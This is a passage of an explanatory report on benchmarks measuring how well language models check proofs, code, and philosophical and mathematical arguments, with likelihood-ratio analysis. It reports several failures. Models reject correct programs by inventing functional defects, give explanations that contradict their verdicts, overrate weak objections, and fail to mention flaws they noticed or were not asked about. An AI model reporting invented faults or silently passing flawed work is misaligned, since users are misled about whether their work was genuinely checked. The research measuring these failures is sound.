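For a given F1, a lower pass rate makes the ratio larger, because more of the checker's mistakes are then false alarms and fewer are misses. The ratio is therefore smallest when p = 1 and every mistake is a miss:

minimum ratio = n × F / [2s × (1 − F)].

The table applies this to the best model in each set. The human ratios are exact because both of the experts' rates are known. The science and mathematics sets have no human baseline. The scores are F1 × 100.

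| Material | Best model's F1 | F1 for accepting everything | Minimum ratio, best model | Ratio, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 93.7 | 44 | 19 | 1.7 |
| Science answers | 79.9 | 67 | 2.0 | – |
| Mathematics answers | 87.2 | 67 | 3.4 | – |
| Programs | 98.1 | 67 | 26 | 45 |
| Arguments about programs | 97.0 | 51 | 31 | 11 |
| Law, by sentence | 90.1 | 67 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
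| Surgery, by sentence | 93.6 | 81 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Lojban, by sentence | 90.3 | 55 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Compared with people, models did best on the medical exam questions. The human baseline was a single clinician, who accepted 57 of the 62 sound solutions but also 89 of the 160 flawed ones. Only 39% of the clinician's approvals were therefore right. The best model, o3, accepted at most 8 flawed solutions, and at least 88% of its approvals were right. The researchers point out that a panel of clinicians might have done better.

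F1 scores from different sets are hard to compare. The best scores for medicine and surgery are almost identical, 93.7 and 93.6, but a checker that accepted everything would have scored 44 on the medical exam answers and 81 on the surgery sentences, because most of the surgery sentences were sound. The model's minimum ratio for surgery is low for the same reason, though its real ratio may be much higher. If it accepted 91% of sound sentences, as the panel of three clinicians did, its ratio would be about 10, close to theirs.

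The same problem affects the Lojban result. In the first round, every model fell well below the human expert, and in the second round only o3 matched the expert. However, the expert's F1 of 92.1 came from a sample of 181 sentences, 46% of them sound, while the models judged 1,047 sentences, 38% of them sound. With the same pass and catch rates, the expert would have scored about 89.7 on the models' sentences, slightly below o3's 90.3. The other models would still have been behind, but by less than in the published scores.

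### Seeing that something is wrong and saying what

The checkers were worse at describing flaws than at noticing them. On the medical questions, o3 rejected at least 95% of the flawed solutions but described the experts' error in only 80%. For arguments about programs, the figures were 97% and 77%. The gap sometimes depended on the model. GPT-4o recognised flawed science solutions about as well as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4, but was worse at explaining what was wrong with them.

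The ranking of the models also changed with the field. The researchers found that o3-mini, which had done well on code in the first round, explained flaws in legal arguments very poorly, as did GPT-4o, while the Claude models did well. The law set contains only 40 solutions to ten questions, so these results are uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that checks code well will also check a contract argument well.

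Some of the gap between noticing an error and describing it reflects disagreement about what the error is. For science and mathematics, the researchers gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions side by side, told it which was which, and asked for the first error. Its answers matched the authors' notes in 79% of science cases and 91% of mathematics cases. Without that help, the best model reached 69% and 87%. So checkers miss some errors that they can find by comparing two versions, but even with the comparison, about a fifth of o3's science answers didn't match the notes.

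A checker can also find a real flaw that the experts didn't record, which would count as a failure here. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test with flaws planted in the designs of machine-learning studies, has a separate category for real flaws that weren't planted. To match the planted flaw, a single objection must identify the element that was changed, what it was changed to, and why the change causes a problem. Any remedy it recommends must not put the planted flaw back.

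### Right conclusions from wrong reasoning

Some of the hardest cases in FindTheFlaws are arguments that reach the right conclusion for a bad reason. Suppose a program should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. It sorts the list in ascending order and returns the second-to-last number, so for 3, 5, 5 it returns 5 instead of 3. An argument might claim that the program is wrong because sorting puts −10 after −2. The conclusion is right, but the reason is false because sorting puts −10 before −2.

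Recchia and colleagues collected 294 arguments that reached the right verdict about a program but contained an error. The best model's explanation of the error matched the expert's in 40% of these cases, compared with 77% when the argument reached the wrong verdict. For human programmers, the figures were 26% and 60%. The researchers read through common failures and found that both models and people often overlooked subtle errors when the verdict was right.

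The experts' low agreement suggests that some of these cases are ambiguous. An argument may contain several weak points, and two programmers can reasonably pick different ones. The 40% therefore doesn't mean that the model missed the flaw in the other 60% of arguments. Still, the drop between the two kinds of argument is large for both models and people. A plausible reason is that a checker that can work out whether the program runs correctly can reject an argument with the wrong conclusion without following its reasoning, but has to examine the reasoning when the conclusion is right.

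The same shortcut, which may also have made ProcessBench easier, works on most of the collection because the researchers focused on errors serious enough to cause a wrong final answer. High scores on these sets are therefore weaker evidence that a model can find flaws in arguments whose conclusion is disputed, or true but badly supported.

### Why the field isn't the only difference

In the table, models appear to check medical reasoning better than mathematics or science. A model's approval multiplied the odds that an argument was sound by at least 19 in medicine, while the ratio in science might be as low as 2. Other things also differed between the fields, so this doesn't necessarily mean that medical arguments are easier to check.

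The medical errors came from an earlier model, on questions chosen because it had answered them wrongly. A newer model may recall the correct answers, since the exam questions have been public since 2021 and may have been in its training data. In science, experts deliberately wrote flawed solutions, and the questions were meant to be hard even for someone with a search engine. These differences could produce the gap even if a model were equally good at following arguments in both fields.

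The CELS results also describe how often a checker accepts single sentences, while someone who asks for a check of a legal argument usually wants a verdict on the whole argument. False alarms add up over a long argument. If a checker accepts 95% of sound sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will accept all ten sentences of a sound solution only about 60% of the time. But a flawed solution often contains several wrong sentences, which gives the checker more than one chance to detect a flaw.

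Law, surgery and Lojban are easier to compare because experts judged all three sentence by sentence. The best models came close to the human baseline in each, and the minimum ratios, from 3.3 to 7.6, are too imprecise to rank the fields. FindTheFlaws doesn't clearly show a general difference in how well models check legal, medical and linguistic reasoning. The difficulty of the questions and the origin of the errors explain at least as much of the results as the type of argument does.

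### Correct programs that models reject

Code allows a cleaner test, because researchers can make a working and a broken version of the same program and run both. Jin and Chen (2026) did this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with more than 700 short programming tasks from the benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task has a plain-language description, a correct program and a buggy one. The models had to judge each program from its code and the description, without running it.

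The researchers used three prompts. One asked only whether the code met the requirement, the next also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table gives the percentages for HumanEval, which has 164 tasks.

| Checker | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
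|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |

Even with the simplest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Most accepted few buggy ones, so their approvals were much more informative than their rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 30 times as likely to approve a correct program as a buggy one, although that ratio rests on only four buggy programs that it accepted and could easily be as low as 12. It was only 3.7 times as likely to reject a buggy program as a correct one. On university-level proofs, Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern, with informative rejections and weak approvals.

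The results were worse on MBPP, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5% of correct programs and accepted 6.6% of buggy ones with the simplest prompt. It was therefore about 6 times as likely to approve a correct program as a buggy one, and 1.6 times as likely to reject a buggy program as a correct one. Some of its rejections of correct programs may have been reasonable. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a description can allow several behaviours while the official solution follows only one, so a model that interprets the task differently will reject a program that passes every test.

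### Asking for a fix

Asking GPT-4o to explain itself mainly made it reject more programs rather than judge them more carefully. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs when asked only for a verdict and 451 when also asked for an explanation and a fix, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. With the longest prompt on HumanEval, GPT-4o would be right in 58% of its rejections if half the programs were buggy, compared with 79% for the simplest prompt.

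Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects. GPT-4o and Llama rejected far more correct code, Gemini hardly changed, and Mistral rejected less on all three benchmarks. When the prompt also asked for a fix, every model except Llama rejected more correct code on all three benchmarks than it had with the explanation prompt. Perhaps asking for a fix implies that the code is broken, just as asking for the first error in a proof seemed to imply that there was one.

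The prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, so these results don't show that reasoning makes judgments worse. A model that has already answered "no" can't use its explanation to reach a better answer. Jin and Chen mention earlier work in which models did better when they analysed the code before giving a verdict than they did with a simple prompt.

The models that rejected so much correct code were also mostly small or old. On the programs in FindTheFlaws, o3 scored an F1 of 98.1, so it rejected fewer than 4% of the correct ones even if all its mistakes were false alarms. The comparison is rough because the programs and prompt were different, but it suggests that models don't inevitably reject a quarter of working code. The difference may be partly because o3 reasons before answering.

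### The defects that models invent

Correct programs have no bugs to describe, so Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for rejecting them in 4,190 cases.

| Claimed defect | Share of false rejections (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm or missing step | 48.2 |
| Failure to meet a requirement that the task doesn't contain | 14.1 |
| Wrong boundary, such as "less than" instead of "at most" | 13.2 |
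| Conflict with a requirement that the model misread | 11.7 |
| Everything else | 12.8 |

Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare, so most of the false rejections described a functional fault that wasn't there, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. By contrast, nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms about university-level proofs exaggerated the importance of a real omission.

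Invented bugs are easier to refute than invented gaps in a proof, because a programmer can ask the model for an input that makes the program fail and then try it. If the reported bug is that a loop stops one item too early, a single run on a short list will usually show whether it does. Jin and Chen suggest that prompts should require such a counterexample and the exact part of the requirement that the program violates.

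Sometimes a model's explanation contradicted its verdict. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for these contradictions. It found 61 in its own answers, and in 93% of them it had rejected the code while its explanation supported it. It found 147 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers, and in 88% of those Gemini had approved the code while describing a defect. A user who reads only the "yes" in such an answer would think the model had found no flaw, when it had described a possible one.

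### Right about the bug, wrong about its type

For buggy programs that the models correctly rejected, the researchers checked whether the models' explanations matched the known bug. The models described the right symptom in 91% to 100% of explanations, depending on the model and the benchmark, but named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%. Symptoms are easier to identify because there are only a few categories, and "gives the wrong output" fits many bugs.

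The lower figures probably understate how useful the explanations were. In a published example, a program counts the digits of a number by removing them one at a time, but its loop stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified the faulty stopping condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0, which is enough for a programmer to fix the bug. The evaluation still counted this as a mismatch, because the model described the fault as missing logic and the official category was a wrong value.

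Unnecessary steps in a program were harder to diagnose than missing ones. Explanations matched the official category 81% of the time when the program lacked a necessary step, but 55% named the wrong category when it contained an unnecessary one.

### Letting the program decide

To reduce the false rejections, Jin and Chen built a filter that uses the model's proposed fix. When the model rejects a program, the filter runs the original and fixed versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If both versions pass and behave identically, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to an approval. It does the same if the original passes and the fixed version fails. If the original fails and the fixed version passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the model gets up to two more attempts.

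The filter cut the average share of correct programs rejected across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Misses rose slightly in most cases, because some buggy programs passed the tests and the filter wrongly overturned their rejections. The filter re-examines only rejections, so it can't find a bug that the model missed. Formal checking in Lean had a similar effect on proofs, cutting false alarms without reducing misses.

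The improvement is partly a result of the experiment's design. The benchmark's tests help define which programs are correct, so running them is close to looking up the answer. A programmer who already has such tests can run them without a model. The filter would be most useful to someone with few tests, but it would then rely more on tests written by GPT-4o, and a model that invents requirements when reviewing code may also invent them when writing tests.

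## Philosophical and ethical arguments

Running a program shows whether it works, but no comparable test settles whether people have free will or which moral theory is right. Cooper and colleagues therefore give models the smaller task of reading a text that defends a position and rating how good one objection to it is. The researchers compare the model's ratings with their own.

### Rating objections instead of conclusions

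This approach assumes that people can agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. Cooper and colleagues use the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. One objection is that our moral judgments sometimes depend on more than consequences. In trolley problems, many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five. Another objection is that utilitarianism has problems when the total amount of well-being is infinite. A reader who hasn't decided whether utilitarianism is true can still see that the first objection challenges a more central part of the theory and that the second is harder to dispute. If the defender has limited the theory to finite cases, the second hardly matters. An objection's quality depends on what it answers, so the researchers always rate it against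 a particular text.

They support the assumption by pointing out that philosophers have settled few of their major debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important. This is also why philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

Two of the rating scales, centrality and strength, run from 0 to 1. Centrality measures how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and strength measures how far the objection refutes those claims. Their product is the amount by which a reader who began fully convinced of the position should lower their confidence. Raters often give different scores on the two scales but reach a similar product. For the objection that approval voting still requires strategic thinking, one rater gave a centrality of 0.34 and a strength of 0.94 (product 0.32), while another gave 0.50 and 0.67 (product 0.34).

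The 951 objections respond to 442 positions from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. The positions range in length from one line to many pages, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, an announcement of an early version of the dataset. Models wrote 478 of the objections. The researchers chose some of the model-written objections because their best model judges disagreed about them, so those objections are probably harder to rate than a random sample.

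### Deriving an "ought" from Aunt Dahlia

Many philosophers hold that purely factual statements can't imply a moral one, a view known as the is–ought gap. One text in the dataset claims to bridge the gap with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

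The conclusion follows from two premises that the text presents as fact. The first is about what somebody believes, and the second is that her beliefs are true.

Premise 1 only reports a belief, so even someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it. Three experts gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to the objection that premise 1 already contains an "ought".

Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, rated the same objection 0.9. Its response recognized that premise 1 describes a belief, but then said that the content of the belief covertly introduces a moral claim, and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, and consider it fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding rated examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these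 mistakes.

A better objection targets premise 2. For the argument to work, that premise has to mean, among other things, that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. This is a moral claim, so the argument already has a moral premise. The three experts scored this objection 0.95, 1 and 1. Since the argument does fail to bridge the gap, a checker could reject it for the tempting but mistaken reason and still reach the right verdict.

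A defender of the argument might still have a reply to the better objection. Premise 2 does not mention morality and could be true of someone whose only beliefs are about the weather, so the defender might say it is a factual claim about how reliable a person is. The experts' near-perfect scores show that they found the objection convincing, but do not prove that no good reply exists.

### Ranking the better objection first

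The main test checks whether the model scores two objections to the same position in the same order as Emery Cooper, the main rater. If it does, the error is 0. If it reverses them, the error is the difference between her two overall scores, and if it gives them equal scores, the error is half that difference. Reversing objections that she scored at 0.45 and 0.43 gives an error of only 0.02, while reversing the two about Aunt Dahlia would give an error of 1. The researchers average these errors within each position and then across positions.

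The table covers 856 pairs of objections to 255 positions. Random scores put half of the pairs in the wrong order and give an error of 0.173, so always choosing the wrong order would give an error of about 0.35. The last column is each model's error divided by that maximum. It can be read as the share of pairs in the wrong order, with larger differences in quality counting for more.

| Judge | Ranking error | Share of the maximum error (%) |
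|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.103 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 42 |
| Random scores | 0.173 | 50 |

GPT-5's error was less than half that of random scoring. Each error figure has a margin of about 0.02 either way, so GPT-5 was clearly better than GPT-4o but perhaps not better than Opus 4.1. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

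The models may have achieved some of this success by recognising writing styles. Long objections by the researchers were almost always strong, and those by models were disproportionately weak, so a judge could do fairly well by guessing who wrote each one.

A good ranking also doesn't require accurate scores. Opus 4's score of 0.9 for the tempting objection wouldn't affect its ranking if it gave the better one 0.95. Models did much worse on the scores themselves. The average overall score in the dataset is a little above 0.3, and only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than a judge that gave every objection this average. Squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, which explains part of this result. But a checker that reports whether a serious objection exists has to assess how good an objection is, not just whether it is better than another.

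### Little benefit from extended reasoning

Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair using an extended "thinking" stage before answering. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. No pair differed by more than 0.015. On competition proofs, by contrast, more reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's balanced F1 for judging steps by 13 points.

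The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't transfer to philosophy. Another possible reason is that the models were already reasoning without the extra stage. Opus 4 wrote a paragraph on most of the scales before scoring the Aunt Dahlia objection. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding more thinking to a written analysis, which may be smaller than the effect of reasoning compared with no reasoning at all.

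A small later test partly supports this second explanation. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned first. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, improved less, from 0.108 to 0.100. These errors come from a small part of the dataset, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 0.080.

### Results from 2026

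By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 positions and had been named Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined it with two other tests into a single score. They report that the best models still score well below the level they expect from an ideal judge on LMCA. They loosely estimate that scores will start approaching that level about a year later.

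The scoring has changed too. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, the new score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The researchers expect an ideal judge to score about 85 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the combined index, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91, but LMCA makes up only 60% of that index.

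Another part of the index tests decision theory, which is also one of LMCA's subjects, using multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Many concern an agent whose choice reveals what copies of it will do. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. This suggests that models can be nearly perfect at working out what follows in such a situation and still disagree with experts about how good an argument is. The comparison is limited, because LMCA covers many other subjects and uses ratings instead of multiple-choice answers.

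The third part tests whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to claims A and B together than to A alone. This test doesn't require knowing whether A is true. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning, though consistent ones can still be wrong.

In the study with Qwen, the model also overrated poor objections. The human expert had given 100 of the objections 0.1 or less. Before any extra training, Qwen gave the model-written ones an average of 0.72 and the human-written ones an average of 0.62. It gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written objections and 10% of the human-written ones. Fluent, confident writing may have misled it, but LMCA also includes some model-written objections that were selected because other judges overrated them. After training on expert ratings, Qwen gave none of the 100 a score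 of 0.9 or more. Its ranking of the objections also improved, and the improvement held when they were reworded, so it hadn't just memorised the phrasing.

Some users ask a model to find objections to an argument and then ask it which are serious. If the model overrates weak objections that sound good, the argument's author will spend time answering them, and the model will rarely report that a sound argument has no flaws.

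### How far the experts agree

The results so far depend on treating expert ratings as correct, but the experts sometimes disagree. Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement as the average difference between two sets of ratings, with half the weight on the overall score, a fifth on the product of centrality and strength, and the rest on four other scales. Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld differed by 0.139 on the 209 objections they both rated, while GPT-5 differed from Cooper by 0.208 on the same objections. Including comparisons with two other raters, the experts differed from Cooper about 70% to 80% as much as GPT-5 did.

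The researchers also asked several people to rate 52 objections independently and then discuss them. Four raters completed the whole set and two completed part of it. They discussed the objections for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. The researchers told raters not to change a score merely because others disagreed.

| Ratings | Average difference from the experts' final average |
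|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The figures from before the discussion are the fairer comparison with GPT-5, because it was not given the other raters' reasons. Even by those figures, every expert came closer than GPT-5 to the final average. The experts had an advantage, since their own final scores went into that average.

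Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the text differently or had different views on how much detail an objection needs. Discussion reduced the vast majority of these disagreements to 0.3 or less between any two raters, although differences of interpretation were often hard to resolve. Raters largely agreed about the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion, as expected under the researchers' assumption.

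Three large disagreements remained. In one, raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned a text claiming that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only the actions of others can. The objection compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth. Both face the same limits, so it seems odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Three raters gave this objection 0.70 or more overall, but Cooper gave it 0.35 because it depends on an intuition she found less compelling. The 2025 ranking test used her scores as the standard, so a model that agreed with the other three could lose points.

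The third disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The objection was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether the argument had already accounted for the restriction on choice, since anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows about it.

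### When judging the argument means judging the conclusion

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that raters can't always avoid taking a side. If a position depends openly on the existence of God and the objection is simply that God doesn't exist, the rater has to judge the question the method was meant to avoid. Intuitions cause a similar problem, because the examples a person finds compelling often match the conclusions they already accept.

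Raters also have to decide how much of the surrounding debate to consider. One text argues that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The objection is that choosing the embryo harms nobody, because the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. This relies on person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find the objection convincing at first, but person-affecting views have well-known problems. A rater who considers those problems will give the objection a lower score than one who judges it on first impression.

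The agreement among raters may also depend on who they were, a small group of collaborators. The researchers accept that a different group might have produced different results. People with similar training can share a blind spot, and discussion won't reveal it if everyone in the group has it.

Even if people can rate arguments reliably, good arguments might not lead to true conclusions. Karvetski, Stone and colleagues (2023) tested that link by asking people to choose the better reasoned of two written arguments about problems with known solutions. Experts picked the argument that supported the more accurate solution 74.4% of the time and novices 62.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the quality of an argument is some evidence that its conclusion is true, at least where the answer can be checked. It is hard to test whether the link is as strong in ethics or the philosophy of mind, because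 there are no known answers to check against.

### Finding objections and asking questions

LMCA supplies the objections, but a user who asks a model to check an argument needs the model to find objections itself. Cooper and colleagues have begun to measure this ability too. One model writes a new objection to a position in the dataset, and another scores it after seeing the rating guide and several objections that people have already rated. They consider the scores fairly accurate but don't yet include them in the index.

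Finding counterexamples to definitions is a narrower task. Philosophers often propose a definition and look for something that fits the definition but not the concept, or the reverse. If someone defines a bachelor as an unmarried man, for example, a critic may object that the Pope is an unmarried man but not a bachelor. For each of 20 concepts, Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model repeatedly propose counterexamples and another repair the definition. Experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. Some invalid ones are to be expected when a model must produce a counterexample every time, even if the definition is sound.

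Other researchers ask models for critical questions, which probe an argument without claiming that it fails. The right questions depend on the kind of argument. If someone says that you don't need sunscreen because Dr Smith says so, you can ask whether Dr Smith knows about skin care and whether other experts agree. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions, with nearly 5,000 questions that came from templates or a Llama model. Journalists and fact-checkers marked 61% of the questions as useful, meaning that an answer could challenge the argument. They considered 23% valid but unhelpful, and 16% invalid, for example because the question would fit any text.

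In the last of three trial rounds, two annotators reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.54. When three models labelled new questions using the same guidelines, none reached a kappa above 0.1 with human judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when it only had to match each new question to one that people had already labelled. Its agreement with people doing the same matching was 0.57, although it found no match for about 35% of the questions.

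The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ranked philosophical objections much better than chance. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the difference in performance is that ranking only requires picking the better of two objections, while labelling a question "useful" or "unhelpful" requires using the same threshold as people. A checker faces the same difficulty when it decides whether an objection is serious.

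A useful question may have a reassuring answer. For example, Dr Smith could be a leading dermatologist whose colleagues all agree. The author can therefore use a list of good questions to decide what to check, but the list alone doesn't show whether the argument is flawed.

Fallacy detection comes closer to a clear verdict on whether an argument is flawed. An informal fallacy is a common pattern of bad reasoning, such as circular reasoning, in which an argument assumes what it sets out to prove. According to Cooper and colleagues, the 2022 dataset *Logical Fallacy Detection* covers a fixed set of these patterns and has a harder part about climate change. Such tests can show whether a model recognises familiar mistakes. To reveal false alarms, they must also include sound passages, preferably ones that resemble fallacies, such as a reasonable appeal to an expert. A fallacy's name can also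 make a bad objection sound authoritative, as when Opus 4 called the "ought" in premise 1 a well-known fallacy.

### What "no serious objection" could mean

None of these tests gives a catch rate or a pass rate for philosophical arguments. LMCA always presents an objection, and the tests that have models find objections always ask for one, so the model never has to decide whether a serious objection exists. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio for a no-flaw report from a ranking error, however small.

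Such a report would also need to be defined more precisely than it is for a proof. One option is to call an objection serious if experts give it an overall score of at least 0.5. Three of the four raters gave the objection about freedom such a score, and one rater gave the objection about ethnic quotas such a score. Small objections can also add up. If four separate objections each lower a reader's confidence by a fifth, the reader is left with 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the original confidence. A checker could then truthfully report that no single objection is serious, although together they make the position hard to accept. Even a text with no serious objection may defend a false conclusion, because an argument for the opposite view might be just as good.

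A test could still measure how informative these reports are. Researchers could take positions with a strong objection on record and repair each one by answering the objection or narrowing the claim. The Aunt Dahlia text, for example, could claim only that its conclusion follows from its premises. Experts and several models would then spend a fixed amount of time looking for serious objections to the repaired texts, and the experts would keep the texts for which they found none. Researchers would also need to make harmless edits of similar length to the originals, so that a checker couldn't recognise the repaired texts by their extra caution.

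Each checker would read one version from each pair and either state the strongest objection or report that there was no serious one. Its catch rate would be the share of originals on which it raised a serious objection, and its pass rate would be the share of repaired texts on which it reported none. Experts would rate every objection without knowing who wrote it, to determine whether objections to the originals identified real problems. If, based on these ratings, a checker had raised a strong objection to a repaired text that the experts had overlooked, that text would count as flawed for every checker.

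A checker that caught 80 of 100 originals and passed 90 of 100 repaired texts would be 4.5 times as likely to pass a repaired text as an original. Chance variation in the catch rate alone would leave the true value of this likelihood ratio between about 3 and 7. Disagreement between experts also limits what the test can measure. If ten of the originals had no serious objection after all, a perfect checker would seem to miss ten flaws, and its measured ratio would be at most 10.

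## Flaws that are never mentioned: false premises, omissions and withheld criticism

A catch rate describes a model that has been asked to look for flaws and reports the ones it finds. People also take replies as approval when the model wasn't asked to check or didn't report what it found, or when the flaw is an omission. A student asks a model to finish a half-written solution and assumes the first half is right because the model doesn't criticize it. An author asks for errors, and the model reports none because the argument's weakness is something missing from it. Sometimes a model notices a problem while reasoning but doesn't mention it in the answer. In each case, the user can mistake the reply for a careful check that found nothing.

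### When nobody asks for a check

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much difference it makes to ask models to check a problem's premises. Its benchmark, PCBench, contains 1,200 mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad level. Each has a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises and report any errors. One flawed problem describes a library of 50 books, half in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, and then adds that 20% are in German. A model that simply answers "20 Spanish books" has ignored the contradiction.

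The table shows how often six of the 15 models pointed out the flaw. The last two columns give the upper limit on the likelihood ratio of a reply that mentions no flaw.

| Model | Flaws mentioned, not asked (%) | Flaws mentioned, asked (%) | Limit, not asked | Limit, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
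| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

When asked to look for flaws, o4-mini found about three quarters of them, so it could recognise most. Without that instruction, it mentioned so few that a user could infer practically nothing from its silence. The true ratios with the instruction may be well below the limits, because Li and colleagues didn't add it to the sound problems and so couldn't count the false alarms it causes.

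Models noticed direct contradictions most often and errors in a worked solution much less often. In one example, a man can use 80% of an 80-foot tree for planks, but the solution multiplies 80 by 0.6, so it gives his earnings as $72 instead of $96. The user asks only why the last step multiplies by 1.2. DeepSeek-V3 correctly explained that each plank sells for $1.20 but didn't mention that the total was wrong.

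### Newer models still differ widely

All of those models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and some newer ones object far more readily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test in which researchers alter results from recent mathematics papers to make them false and then ask models to prove them. A model succeeds if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 just 4.5%. At these rates, if GPT-5.5 claims to have proved a similar statement whose truth is unknown, the odds that the statement is true rise by a factor of at most 3.5, compared with at most 1.05 for Opus 4.6.

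In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (October 2026), Yang and Wang tested models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems they had written. In each pair, one problem is solvable and the other is physically impossible because one value or assumption was changed. The prompt didn't warn that a problem might be impossible, but every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible problems in their first run, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. With few exceptions, the models rarely rejected a solvable problem.

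Even the perfect scores are consistent with a true miss rate of about 10%, and results can change between runs. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in another run about a day later. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much. The required status may also have prompted objections that an ordinary request would not.

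Small models can be much worse at flagging false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. The model answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises as if the premises were true, and declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions. It was therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to give an ordinary answer to a sound question as to a flawed one.

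Users should therefore ask explicitly for a check, even when they mainly want something else, and shouldn't take a lack of unrequested criticism to mean that the model checked and found no flaws. However, asking can also increase false alarms. On nine of the mechanics pairs, Yang and Wang also tried a prompt that told models to check the problem and let them label it "flawed". Every model that had missed a flaw rejected more of the impossible problems, but five models also rejected more of the solvable ones.

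### Wrong entries and missing entries

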